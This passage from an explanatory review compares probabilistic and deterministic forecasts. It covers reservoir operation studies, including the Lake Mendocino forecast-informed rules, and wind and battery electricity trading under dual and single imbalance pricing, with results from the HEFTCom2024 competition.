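An operator keeping the reservoir at a set level has to adjust the release every month, so the effects of good and bad forecasts average out. A supply operator with plenty of water releases what the town needs, whatever the forecast. In these simulations, some supply operators went decades without needing to cut the release. The forecast affected their decisions only during severe droughts, so a usually accurate forecaster who was wrong in one drought could do more harm than good.

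Reservoir size matters for the same reason. Cassagnole and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Maurer and Lettenmaier of six Missouri River reservoirs. Perfect forecasts were worth only 1.8% more than forecasts with no predictive skill, but 7.1% more when the researchers reduced the storage by nearly a third.

In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues used real seasonal forecasts and designed eight reservoirs of different sizes for each site. The forecasts improved on the rules at 25 of the 32 reservoirs but not at six others. The record for the remaining reservoir ended too soon to tell. That reservoir and four of the six without improvement were at Serpentine, where the forecasts were least skilful.

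Two of the Serpentine reservoirs show how much luck is involved. In the smaller one, the forecasts led the operator to cut supplies from mid-2009, which kept the reservoir from running dry. The larger one's operator made the same good decision, but that reservoir had been critically low for years, so earlier mistakes mattered too. In late 2008 the forecasts had led the operator to meet demand in full, and the reservoir failed a few months later.

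Turner and colleagues recommend checking whether a forecast is consistently skilful over short periods. At two of the sites, randomly chosen three-year periods were enough to show significant skill, but at Serpentine and Burrinjuck it took five years. A manager may face only a few severe droughts in a career, so forecasts that help on average may still seem not worth the risk.

These experiments don't compare probabilistic with deterministic forecasts, because the operators with forecasts always acted on single values. When the forecasts were real, they used the median of a 1,000-member ensemble. But the operators without forecasts followed rules that accounted for the whole range of past inflows. Some of the harm could therefore have the same cause as the generating company's loss when it promised the forecast mean instead of the climatological 0.2 quantile. Rerunning the second experiment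 with the full ensemble would show how much.

### An ensemble against its own mean

Peñuela, Hutton and Pianosi (2020), in *Assessing the value of seasonal hydrological forecasts for improving water resource management*, compared probabilistic and deterministic forecasts for two reservoirs in south-west England, which hold about 20 million and 5 million cubic metres. From November to April, the water company can pump water from a river into the larger one. Pumping protects against a dry summer, but it is expensive, and the money is wasted if spring rain would have filled the reservoir anyway.

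The usual practice in the UK is to plan for a repeat of the worst drought on record, which here was the winter of 1975–76. The assumed drought is also a single-value forecast, but a deliberately pessimistic one. The researchers simulated the winters from 2005 to 2016 and compared this practice with plans based on ECMWF's 25-member seasonal forecasts. They tested five sets of priorities, ranging from stored water alone to pumping costs alone.

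The managers' real priority is to secure the water first and save money second. A simulated operator with this priority, using all 25 ensemble members after bias correction, ended the winter with more water and spent less on pumping than under current practice. When the simulation used only the ensemble mean, the operator saved money but ended with less water than under current practice. This happened with all five sets of priorities, even when the only priority was water.

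A full reservoir can't store the extra water from a wet winter, which probably explains the result. Suppose a reservoir is 10 million cubic metres short of full, and natural inflow over the winter will be either 4 million or 16 million, with equal chances. The mean is 10 million, so an operator who plans for the mean won't pump. But a dry winter will leave the reservoir 6 million short, and in a wet one the extra 6 million will spill. On average the reservoir ends the winter 3 million short, although the plan showed it exactly full. The ensemble shows the dry winters separately, so the operator can allow for them when deciding whether to pump.

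Peñuela and colleagues also tried smaller ensembles. With 10 to 20 randomly chosen members, the results stayed close to those with 25. With only five, the operator stored less water and saved more money than intended, the same problem as with the mean but less severe.

The water company might not need a weather forecast to get much of this benefit. The researchers also tested ensemble streamflow prediction, which starts a river model from current conditions and runs it with the weather of each past year. When the operator prioritized water over cost, this method stored slightly more water than the ECMWF forecasts but led to higher pumping costs than current practice. It improved on current practice in both water and cost only when the operator weighted them equally. The researchers call the method hard to beat because it is simpler, and the advantage of the seasonal forecasts may not justify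 the extra work.

The corrected ECMWF forecasts were less skilful than this simpler method on the standard score, but they were more useful to managers who prioritized water supply because of the direction of their errors. The uncorrected forecasts were usually too low and led to needless pumping. The corrected forecasts were too high on average, which reduced pumping without leaving the reservoirs short of water.

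This is direct evidence that the forecast's format matters, but the gain in stored water was small, less than 2% of average end-of-winter storage. Most of the improvement in pumping costs came from one dry winter, 2010–11, and most of the improvement in stored water came from another, 2011–12. The simulated operator also knew the demand for water in advance.

### Comparisons that found little difference

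Cassagnole and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Boucher and colleagues simulated the operation of the Baskatong hydropower reservoir in Canada during a flood on the Gatineau River. Deterministic forecasts and uncorrected ensemble forecasts led to equally good management. The ensemble did better only after the researchers corrected its biases.

This fits the theory that probabilistic forecasts have an advantage only if their probabilities are reliable. If every member of an ensemble is too low, an operator who counts the members above the flood limit will underestimate the risk, much like one who uses a single forecast that is too low. A single flood is also a weak test, because a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of an extreme inflow may get no credit unless it occurs.

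Other null results come from studies that didn't use the whole ensemble. Peñuela and colleagues compare a 2010 study by Alemu and colleagues, which reported an average economic benefit of 7% from seasonal ensembles, with a 2016 study by Anghileri and colleagues, which found no significant improvement. They suggest the 2016 study may have found none because it used only the ensemble mean. But the two studies covered different reservoirs, so their results could differ for other reasons.

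### The expensive error in hydropower

The French experiment by Cassagnole and colleagues, in which overestimates of inflow cost more revenue than underestimates, doesn't test format either. They generated 50-member ensembles but gave their scheduling model only the mean, so the spread itself never affected a decision. The ensembles with too narrow a spread lost revenue because their means were too low in wet periods and too high in dry ones.

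The experiment does show how errors in each direction cause losses when water carries over from one day to the next. Each hypothetical reservoir could hold five days of average inflow. When forecasts were too high, the operator emptied the reservoir early to make room for water that never came. That left too little water to run the turbines at full power when prices were highest. At a typical reservoir, the turbines spent about 500 fewer hours close to full power over the four years than with perfect forecasts.

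When forecasts were too low, the operator kept the reservoir high and then had to release unexpected water. The operator generated power for up to 7.4% more hours, often at low power and poor prices, but total output fell by up to 0.6%. At some reservoirs, forecasts that were too low on wet days led to about 80% more spillage than perfect forecasts did. Forecasts that were too high caused almost no extra spillage.

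The revenue figures don't include damage from the spills. Overestimates reduced electricity revenue more than underestimates did, but a town below the dam would have suffered more from underestimates. Arsenault and Côté, in a 2019 study that Cassagnole and colleagues cite, found the same pattern of spills at five reservoirs in Quebec when they made seasonal forecasts 7% too high or 7% too low. An operator responsible for both power and flood safety would need to know the chances of high and low inflows and decide how to weigh lost revenue against flood damage.

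### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, supplies water to about 650,000 people and protects towns along the Russian River from floods. Much of its water comes from a few winter storms called atmospheric rivers, which carry moisture in from the Pacific. Under rules from the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to keep part of the reservoir empty in the flood season, so it released any water above a seasonal limit, even when no storm was on the way. If the spring was then dry, the reservoir might not refill.

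Since 2017, the Corps, the local water agency Sonoma Water and several research partners have tested an alternative called forecast-informed reservoir operations. HDR's *Lake Mendocino Full Viability Assessment* (2020), by an engineering consultancy, compared four new rules with the existing one:

- The ensemble rule has no seasonal limit and uses a 15-day ensemble to decide how much water to release.
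- The hybrid rule combines the ensemble rule with the existing limits.
- The modified hybrid rule also allows more storage from 15 February, to help the reservoir refill in spring.
- The deterministic rule uses a five-day single-value forecast and allows up to 11,000 acre-feet above the seasonal limit. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

The consultants used simulations of the years 1985 to 2017, plus enlarged versions of four historical storms to represent very rare floods.

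| Rule | Peak storage in a typical year (acre-feet) | Uncontrolled spill, 1-in-100-year level (cubic feet per second) | Uncontrolled spill, 1-in-500-year level (cubic feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 77,321 | 2,940 | 7,342 |
| Ensemble | 96,603 | 1,133 | 5,260 |
| Hybrid | 84,227 | 618 | 3,278 |
| Modified hybrid | 87,945 | 602 | 3,231 |
| Deterministic | 86,930 | 1,160 | 5,168 |

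All four forecast-based rules increased storage and reduced the peak spill, so even a deterministic forecast was much better than none. The ensemble rule had almost the same peak spills as the deterministic rule but added twice as much storage. The modified hybrid rule stored about as much as the deterministic rule, and its 1-in-100-year spill was about half as large.

The rules that use an ensemble did better in both comparisons, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the forecast format. Those rules also use forecasts that extend 15 days ahead instead of five, and they have different storage limits. To test the format alone, the consultants would have needed to replace the ensemble with its mean and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

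However, the reservoir spilled for longer under the ensemble rule than under the existing rule in three of the four simulated 500-year storms, probably because it held more water when the storm began. In the enlarged 1995 storm, it spilled for 22 hours instead of 7. The hybrid rules prevented any spill in that storm, which suggests that keeping some fixed empty space helps protect against forecasts that are wrong about the largest storms.

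Further downstream, none of the new rules changed the 100-year flood flow by as much as 1% at any of the four towns HDR examined. The reservoir collects natural runoff from only about 105 of the watershed's 1,485 square miles, so most of the floodwater in the lower valley never passes through the dam.

### From the experiment to the official rule

The Corps used the hybrid rule at the reservoir in water years 2019 and 2020, which run from October to September. The first was fairly wet, and the second was the third driest in 127 years. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that the new approach increased storage by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet, in 2020.

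On 22 October 2025, officials signed a revised water control manual that made forecast-informed operation permanent. The manual lets the Corps store up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water in the space reserved for floods when forecasts show doing so is safe.

The manual doesn't rely on the ensemble rule. The July 2025 draft proposal tied the extra storage to five-day deterministic forecasts from the National Weather Service, according to a notice on the *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* page of RRFC, the local flood control district. The Western States Water Council (2026) also describes the Corps' finished manual as using five-day forecasts.

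The official rule combines a single-number forecast with a fixed cap, but the people applying it can also see the uncertainty. Sonoma Water runs an ensemble-based tool every day to show the range of possible storage levels and river flows, and the Corps decides whether to use the extra space at all. The cap provides a safety margin by limiting how much extra water the reservoir can be holding when a flood arrives that the forecast missed. It may also mean storing less water in years when the ensemble would have shown that more was safe. In HDR's simulations, the deterministic rule gained about 9,600 acre-feet in a typical year and the ensemble rule about 19,300.

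CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a status page from the Scripps research centre that helps lead the project, reports about 54,500 acre-feet of extra water at Lake Mendocino from 2017 to the end of March 2026. In April 2026, The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* quoted an engineer who said that the reservoir held 84,000 acre-feet and would have held less than 68,000 without forecast-informed operations. Nearby Lake Sonoma has gained a total of about 76,000 acre-feet since 2023 under a temporary arrangement, and Sonoma Water hopes the lake's manual will be updated by 2030.

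These figures measure the benefit of using forecasts over ignoring them, as the old rule did. They don't show how much of the water an operator would have saved with a deterministic forecast alone. Nine winters are also too few to test how a rule performs in a 100-year flood, so the evidence on safety still comes mainly from simulations.

### How managers respond to uncertainty

Much of the water in California's Sierra Nevada falls as winter snow, and managers use forecasts of the spring runoff to decide how much to release from reservoirs from April to July. In *Uncertainty in Seasonal Runoff Forecasts Affects Water Management Decisions*, Stillinger, Costello and colleagues studied what managers do when these forecasts are uncertain. They analysed 416 observations of releases, runoff forecasts, the forecasts' reported uncertainty and the space available in the reservoirs. Their statistical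 model also allowed for lasting differences that the data didn't measure directly.

When the uncertainty rose by 10 units, managers released about 6 units less, even if the mean forecast stayed the same. They seem to have hedged against a dry spring, like the operator in the earlier example who held back a third of the water. California's summers are dry, so managers may be unable to replace water released in spring until the following winter.

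The effect was weaker when the forecast volume was larger, as you would expect if managers worry less about shortages and more about running out of room when plenty of water is on its way. But the study is observational, and uncertain forecasts may coincide with other reasons for caution, such as unusual snow patterns.

The result also doesn't show whether the managers held back the right amount. Stillinger and colleagues suggest that more certain forecasts would lead managers to release more water without being told to. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the cost of a shortage, which the study didn't measure. Managers who hedge like this would probably lose less from a deterministic forecast than the simulated operators who took the mean at face value. However, they would have to judge the uncertainty themselves each year, whereas the forecasts in this study reported it.

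## Selling electricity: how market rules set the costs of error

A wind farm can't store its output, so the cost of its forecast errors depends mainly on the rules of the market it sells in, whereas a reservoir operator's costs depend on how full the reservoir is. With the same forecast, a wind farm should make very different offers under three common sets of market rules.

### Selling tomorrow's wind today

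Most wholesale electricity markets hold an auction each day for delivery the next day. The wind farm offers an amount of energy for each hour or half-hour and receives the day-ahead price for what it sells. In most EU countries the auction closes at noon, so the farm has to forecast its output 12 to 36 hours ahead.

The farm will almost always produce more or less than it sold. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the grid operator pays other companies to raise or lower their output to cover the difference. In a step called imbalance settlement, the operator then charges or pays the farm for its imbalance, which is its actual output minus the amount it sold.

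Suppose the farm sells 100 MWh at £50 per MWh and produces only 80 MWh. It receives £5,000 from the auction, then has to buy the missing 20 MWh. If the imbalance price is £90 per MWh, that costs £1,800 and leaves £3,200. If the farm had sold only 80 MWh, it would have earned £4,000. The error cost £800, or £40 for each missing MWh.

In the examples below, the generating company from earlier sections is now a wind farm that can produce at most 200 MWh in a trading period. Its forecast is still a normal distribution with mean 100 MWh and standard deviation 20 MWh, and the day-ahead price is £50.

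### Dual pricing

Under dual pricing, the farm buys any shortfall at one price and sells any surplus at another. The shortfall price $\pi_{up}$ is never below the day-ahead price $\pi$, and the surplus price $\pi_{down}$ is never above it. If the farm offers $x$ and produces $y$, its revenue is

$$R = \pi x + \pi_{down}\,(y-x)^+ - \pi_{up}\,(x-y)^+$$

which can be rearranged as

$$R = \pi y - (\pi - \pi_{down})\,(y-x)^+ - (\pi_{up} - \pi)\,(x-y)^+$$

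The first term is what the farm would earn with a perfect forecast, and the offer doesn't affect it. The other two terms are the newsvendor costs, so the best offer is the quantile at the critical ratio:

$$F(x^*) = \frac{\pi - \pi_{down}}{\pi_{up} - \pi_{down}}$$

If the farm sells surpluses at £40 and buys shortfalls at £90, the ratio is 10/50, or 0.2. These prices give the same penalties as before, so the generating company's best offer is still 83 MWh.

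Wen and Pinson note that in a real dual-price market, at most one of the two penalties applies in any hour. When the grid is short of power, farms with a shortfall pay a penalty and farms with a surplus receive the ordinary day-ahead price. When the grid has too much power, only farms with a surplus pay a penalty. A farm doesn't know a day ahead which will happen, so it has to use average penalties. A 40% chance of a £100 shortfall penalty averages to the same £40, and a 50% chance of a £20 surplus penalty to the same £10.

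Those averages give the right quantile if the penalties are unrelated to the farm's own errors. But neighbouring wind farms tend to have the same weather and similar forecasts, so this farm is more likely to fall short when the whole grid is short. The farm should therefore use the average shortfall penalty over the periods when it falls short itself, which will be higher than £40.

In *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007) applied the quantile rule to wind trading. They showed that more accurate point forecasts can reduce a wind farm's penalties, and that accounting for the uncertainty of those forecasts can raise its revenue further.

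Wen and Pinson's more recent simulations, which used data from four small wind farms, had similar results. They set the day-ahead price at €25 per MWh, the surplus penalty at €12 and the shortfall penalty at €4, so the best offer was the 0.75 quantile. Farms that offered this quantile earned more than farms that offered their mean forecast. With a normal forecast, the formula from the second section gives a saving of 20% of imbalance costs. For the invented farm at these prices, that would be about 1% of revenue.

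The four farms also earned more overall from less accurate forecasts when they sold their power jointly. Wen and Pinson started with mean forecasts and adjusted them in two ways, once to minimise squared error and once to maximise profit. The typical errors of the forecasts adjusted for profit were 10% to 15% larger than those of the forecasts adjusted for squared error in all but one version of the profit-sharing rule, and 45% larger in the remaining version.

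Whether it is best to offer more or less than the forecast depends on the market. In another simulation, *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (Wen and Pinson, 2025) kept the day-ahead price at 25 but swapped the penalties, to 4 for a surplus and 12 for a shortfall. The best offer was then the 0.25 quantile.

Dual pricing also rewards farms for selling together, because one farm's surplus can cancel another's shortfall before either pays a penalty. Two identical farms with independent errors would cut their combined imbalance costs by 29%. *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts* tested this with forecasts for eight wind farms in New York State in 2018. It evaluated the joint forecasts with the energy score, which extends the continuous ranked probability score to several quantities and is lower for better forecasts.

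| How the farms sold | Energy score (MW) | Total profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | n/a | $11,624 |
| Together, adding up the farms' own forecasts | 415 | $11,723 |
| Together, with a linear correction | 207 | $12,072 |
| Together, with a neural-network correction | 156 | $12,182 |

Selling together with uncorrected forecasts raised total profit by less than 1%, and three of the eight farms earned less than they would have by selling alone. The linear correction increased the gain to 3.9% and the neural network to 4.8%. With either correction, every farm earned more than it would have alone. All of these offers used the whole distribution, so the comparison measures the value of better probabilities but doesn't test them against a deterministic forecast.

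### Single pricing, when the offer doesn't move the price

In the past few years, most European markets have moved to single pricing, which Britain also uses. Under this system, every farm settles its imbalance at the same price $\pi_S$, whether it has a surplus or a shortfall. This price is usually above the day-ahead price when the grid is short of power and below it when the grid has too much. A farm with a surplus during a shortage helps restore the balance, and it usually earns more than the day-ahead price for the extra energy.

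Revenue is now

$$R = \pi x + (y-x)\,\pi_S = (\pi - \pi_S)\,x + \pi_S\,y$$

The spread is $\pi - \pi_S$. If the farm is too small to affect the imbalance price, its expected revenue rises linearly with its offer when the expected spread is positive and falls linearly when it is negative. The best offer is therefore either its full capacity or nothing. If the farm expects an imbalance price of £47, it should sell its full capacity of 200 MWh in the auction and buy back whatever it fails to produce. If it expects £53, it should sell nothing in the auction and sell all its output at the imbalance price.

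The best offer does not depend on the output forecast, and would be the same whether the mean were 60 MWh or 140 MWh and the standard deviation 5 MWh or 50 MWh. It depends only on whether the expected spread is positive or negative, so a deterministic forecast of the average spread is enough. Selling together brings no extra expected profit either, because the payments for two opposite imbalances at the same price already cancel.

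This strategy is very risky. With an expected imbalance price of £47, selling 200 MWh earns £300 more on average than selling 100 MWh, but if the imbalance price has a standard deviation of £40, that extra income has a standard deviation of £4,000. A farm that is wrong about the sign of the expected spread takes the same risk and loses money on average.

### A risk limit based on the forecast's spread

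Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, keep this strategy but limit the expected squared imbalance to a chosen value $\alpha$. By the earlier formula for expected squared error, the offer then has to stay between

$$\mathbb{E}[y] - \sqrt{\alpha - \mathrm{Var}(y)} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[y] + \sqrt{\alpha - \mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

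The expected spread determines which end of this range the farm should choose. The uncertainty in the output forecast matters again, because it uses up part of the permitted risk and so narrows the range. Suppose the farm sets $\alpha$ at 900, equivalent to a typical imbalance of 30 MWh. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 5 MWh, the farm can offer almost 30 MWh more or less than the mean. This limit falls to about 22 MWh if the standard deviation is 20 MWh, and to about 11 MWh if it is 28 MWh. A deterministic output forecast would give only the centre of the range, not its width.

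Bruninx and colleagues tested the method on an offshore wind farm in Belgium for the first half of 2024. They varied the limit from 0%, which meant offering the mean forecast, to 100%, which meant offering all or nothing. The simulated operator used actual prices instead of price forecasts, so the profits are an upper bound on what a real operator could have earned.

When the simulation assumed that the farm's offers had no effect on the imbalance price, larger positions earned more, as the straight line predicts. The researchers then recalculated the price for each period from other companies' bids to provide balancing power. With this correction, the all-or-nothing strategy made substantial losses, even though the operator knew the original prices in advance. The 25% limit still earned more than offering the mean forecast.

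The farm lost money because it was large compared with the imbalance it was trying to profit from. Belgian offshore farms have capacities above 100 MW, and the national imbalance was smaller than 100 MW in either direction almost 58% of the time.

Suppose the grid will be 60 MWh short and the imbalance price will be £90 per MWh. A farm expecting to produce 150 MWh holds all of it back from the auction. The grid then has 90 MWh too much, the price drops to perhaps £10, and the farm earns £1,500 instead of the £7,500 it would have earned at the day-ahead price of £50. If it had held back only 30 MWh, the grid would still have been short, the imbalance price would have been perhaps £80, and the farm would have earned £8,400.

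### Single pricing, when the offer moves the price

The 2024 Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition built this effect into its revenue formula. Browell and colleagues, who organised it, estimated from recent British data that each extra MWh of surplus lowered the imbalance price by £0.07 per MWh on average. Revenue in each half-hour was therefore

$$R = \pi x + (y-x)\,[\pi_S - 0.07\,(y-x)]$$

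This is a quadratic function of the imbalance. Taking the expectation and setting the slope with respect to $x$ to zero gives the best offer:

$$x^* = \mathbb{E}[y] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi - \pi_S]}{0.14}$$

Since 1/0.14 is about 7.14, the farm should offer its mean output plus 7.14 MWh for each £1 of expected spread. The best offer depends only on the mean output and the mean spread, so this is a case of certainty equivalence. Uncertainty in output costs the farm 0.07 times the variance of output whatever it offers, and only a more accurate forecast can reduce that cost.

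Under this formula, the invented farm should offer about 121 MWh if it expects a spread of £3. The next table gives its expected revenue under all three sets of rules. The two single-pricing columns assume that the farm's output is unrelated to the spread.

| Offer | Dual pricing | Single pricing, fixed price | Single pricing, price responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 MWh | **£4,720** | £4,950 | £4,902 |
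| 100 MWh | £4,601 | £5,000 | £4,972 |
| 121 MWh | £4,070 | £5,064 | **£5,004** |
| 200 MWh | £1,000 | **£5,300** | £4,572 |

The best offer in each column is in bold. The farm has the same output forecast under all three sets of rules, but it needs the 0.2 quantile under dual pricing, nothing from the forecast under single pricing with a fixed price, and the mean when the price responds. A forecast of the full distribution would work in all three cases, although under single pricing the farm also needs a forecast of the spread.

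In the last column, the best offer earns only £32 more than offering the mean, and the farm could easily lose that gain by misjudging the market. The extra 21 MWh would earn nothing if the price responded twice as strongly as the farm assumed, or if the true average spread were half the farm's estimate. With a larger error of either kind, offering the mean would earn more.

It is hard to know how much the price responds to an imbalance. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025) estimates a new straight-line relationship between imbalance and price for each day, and limits how far the offer can depart from the output forecast. *Every minute counts* (2026), a study of how wind farms can adjust their output during imbalance settlement, warns that real imbalance prices don't necessarily follow a straight line, so such a model may be a poor approximation. Browell and colleagues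 acknowledge the same weakness in their figure of 0.07.

### What the competition found

The competition ran from 20 February to 19 May 2024. Each morning, teams forecast the next day's output from the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and the solar panels of East England, about 3.6 GW of capacity in total. For each half-hour, they submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the amount they wanted to sell. The forecasts and offers were genuine, but the trades were simulated from real prices. Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 finished.

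The organisers ranked the forecasts by average pinball loss and the trading by total revenue.

| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | Forecasting rank | Revenue (£ million) | Trading rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 1 | 88.88 | 1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 2 | 88.07 | 4 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 3 | 88.29 | 2 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 4 | 88.18 | 3 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 6 | 85.71 | 13 |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 12 | 87.64 | 7 |

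Teams with better forecasts generally earned more. Among teams with a pinball loss below 31 MWh, excluding outliers, each 1 MWh reduction in the loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% interval £110,000 to £250,000). A team that improved from 25 to 22.5 MWh could expect about £450,000 more, or 0.5% of its revenue. This estimate comes from comparing teams, and the better forecasters may also have been better traders, so it may overstate what a better forecast alone would earn.

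The pinball loss also covered all nine quantiles, while the revenue formula needed only the mean. The competition therefore tested whether good probabilistic forecasters earn more, but couldn't show that a trader needs the quantiles.

Knowledge of the spread could have added much more revenue than knowledge of the output. A team that had offered exactly the amount produced in every half-hour would have earned £92.0 million, about £3 million more than the winner. If it had also known prices perfectly, it would have earned £105.2 million. By the revenue formula, the extra £13.2 million implies a typical spread of about £29 per MWh in either direction. Nobody could have captured most of this extra revenue, because much of the spread comes from imbalances that are nearly impossible to predict the day before.

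Three teams, SVK, Ihubex and GEB, each earned over £500,000 more by adjusting for the spread than they would have by offering their median forecast. No other team gained more than £150,000. SVK calculated what the best offer would have been in each past half-hour and trained a model to predict that offer directly, without forecasting the spread. This is an example of value-oriented forecasting. SVK's adjustments were in the right direction 56% of the time.

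Rnt came second with a different approach. It usually offered its median forecast, but based it on its own AI weather models, while most teams used the same conventional weather forecasts. If most wind farms expect too much wind, they fall short together and the imbalance price rises. A farm that made the same error has to buy at that high price, while a farm that made a different error may have a surplus to sell. Rnt's imbalance was on the profitable side 48.9% of the time, two percentage points more often than that of other teams that mostly offered their median. Measures of accuracy such as pinball loss don't reflect this advantage.

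Some of the extra revenue came with extra risk. In its worst 5% of half-hours, SVK's revenue was below −£591, compared with −£43 for Rnt. But SVK's average loss in its worst half-hours was slightly smaller than Rnt's (£4,547 against £4,657), so the ranking depends on how the user measures risk. The organisers' entry, quantopia, usually sold less than it expected to produce. It lost only £3,431 on average in its worst 5% of half-hours, and its total revenue of £87.96 million was still competitive.

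The competition also showed how quickly a distribution learned from past data can become unreliable. A cable fault had reduced the power Hornsea 1 could deliver, and the organisers' benchmark method, which didn't allow for the fault, earned only £82.23 million. Forecasting output can also require forecasting prices, because a wind farm may stop generating when prices are negative. Hornsea 1 did this for seven hours on 23 March, which none of the teams predicted.

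### One team's forecast for trading

The student team GEB described its method in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). For the forecasting contest, the team trained over 100 quantile models each for wind and solar power. For trading, it trained a separate model to forecast mean output using squared error, because the revenue formula penalises the squared imbalance. It estimated the expected spread as the average spread at the same time of day over the previous two months.

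They later tested alternatives on the competition period and on six months of 2023.

| Basis of the offer | 2023 test (£ million) | Competition period (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Median output | 305.94 | 87.62 |
| Mean output | 306.26 | 87.63 |
| Mean, adjusted for the average spread at all times of day | 305.54 | 87.51 |
| Mean, adjusted for the previous day's spread | 306.03 | 87.64 |
| Mean, adjusted for the average spread at that time of day | 307.26 | 88.00 |
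| Median, adjusted for the average spread at that time of day | 307.22 | 88.00 |

Switching from the median to the mean was right in theory but made little difference, because under the formula a 10 MWh gap between the two costs £7 per half-hour, or about £30,000 over the three months. The spread adjustment was worth much more, but only when it varied with the time of day. Four standard time-series models of the spread did worse than the simple two-month average, probably because they reacted to random movements. If the expected spread is only a few pounds and individual spreads are often ten times larger, a model can easily overestimate the expected spread by more than a factor of two and lose money.

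Pu and colleagues also worked out how the two forecast errors combine. If $e_y$ is the error in forecast output and $e_s$ the error in forecast spread, the lost revenue is

$$0.07\,e_y^2 + 3.57\,e_s^2 + e_y\,e_s \approx 0.07\,(e_y + 7.14\,e_s)^2$$

Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel. A team that forecasts output 50 MWh too high and the spread £7 too low will make almost exactly the right offer. After the competition, Pu and colleagues trained a model to minimize lost revenue, so it could learn to make errors that offset each other. It would have earned £88.12 million in the competition period, compared with £87.76 million for a model with the same inputs trained to predict the spread accurately.

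### Battery trading and price forecasts

A battery's owner makes money by buying electricity in a cheap hour and selling it in an expensive one, much as the Scottish hydropower operator gains by generating at peak times. The owner doesn't know the prices in advance. If the owner's orders go through at any price, profit is proportional to the prices. A deterministic forecast of the mean price in each hour is then enough for an owner who cares only about average profit and is too small to affect prices.

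Many researchers nevertheless use simulated batteries to measure the value of probabilistic price forecasts. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) lists seven studies that used the same basic method. The trader uses the median forecast to pick the cheapest and most expensive hours, then places limit orders, which go through only at the limit price or better. At a level of 0.2, for example, the trader buys only if the price in the cheap hour is below its forecast 0.8 quantile, and sells only if the price in the expensive hour is above its forecast 0.2 quantile.

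*Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies this strategy to German prices with a 2 MWh battery that starts each test half full. If only one of the two orders goes through, the battery ends the day full or empty, and the trader places an extra order the next day that goes through at any price. Hirsch and Ziel avoid this complication by assuming that both orders go through or neither does.

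They prove that a trader using these limit orders can earn more with a forecast that overstates the uncertainty than with the correct distribution. Suppose, for example, that the price has a mean of £40 in the cheap hour and £80 in the expensive hour. The two prices are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of £10. The battery trades 1 MWh with no losses, at a level of 0.2.

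| Basis of the orders | Chance of trading | Average profit per trade | Average profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 64% | £47.00 | £30.08 |
| Standard deviation twice the true value | 91% | £42.03 | £38.24 |
| Mean prices, with no limits | 100% | £40.00 | £40.00 |

The overly wide forecast scores 16% worse on the continuous ranked probability score, but trading on it earns 27% more because its looser limits lead the trader to turn down fewer profitable trades. Trading on the deterministic forecast earns the most because it sets no limits.

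In an auction the trader pays or receives the market price regardless of the order's limit, so a limit can only block a trade. Blocking helps when a trade would lose money, but the 0.8 quantile of the buying price can't be used to determine that, because profit depends on the gap between the buying and selling prices and on the energy the battery loses. A battery that loses 10% when charging and again when discharging sells 0.81 MWh for every MWh it buys, so the selling price has to be about 23% above the buying price to break even.

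Separate limits for each hour also do not account for how prices move together. Suppose the two prices in the example rise and fall by the same amount, perhaps because the price of gas affects both. The gap is then always £40 and every trade is profitable. But the limits block a purchase on the 20% of days when prices are highest and a sale on the 20% when they are lowest. The trader completes the trade on only 60% of days and earns an average of £24, even though the distribution for each hour is exactly right. To set sensible limits, the trader would need a joint distribution of the two prices.

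Hirsch and Ziel therefore recommend against ranking price forecasts by the profits of this strategy. They propose optimising the battery's schedule over joint scenarios for all 24 hours, but warn that even then profit measures forecast quality only roughly. If one forecast is £20 too high in every hour and another is exactly right, a trader who places orders without price limits will choose the same hours with both and earn the same profit.

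The joint distribution is more useful when the owner wants to limit bad days as well as raise average profit. Two schedules can have the same expected profit, but one may rely on a single evening price that is usually moderate and occasionally very high, while the other spreads its sales over several hours. A deterministic forecast doesn't show this difference in risk.
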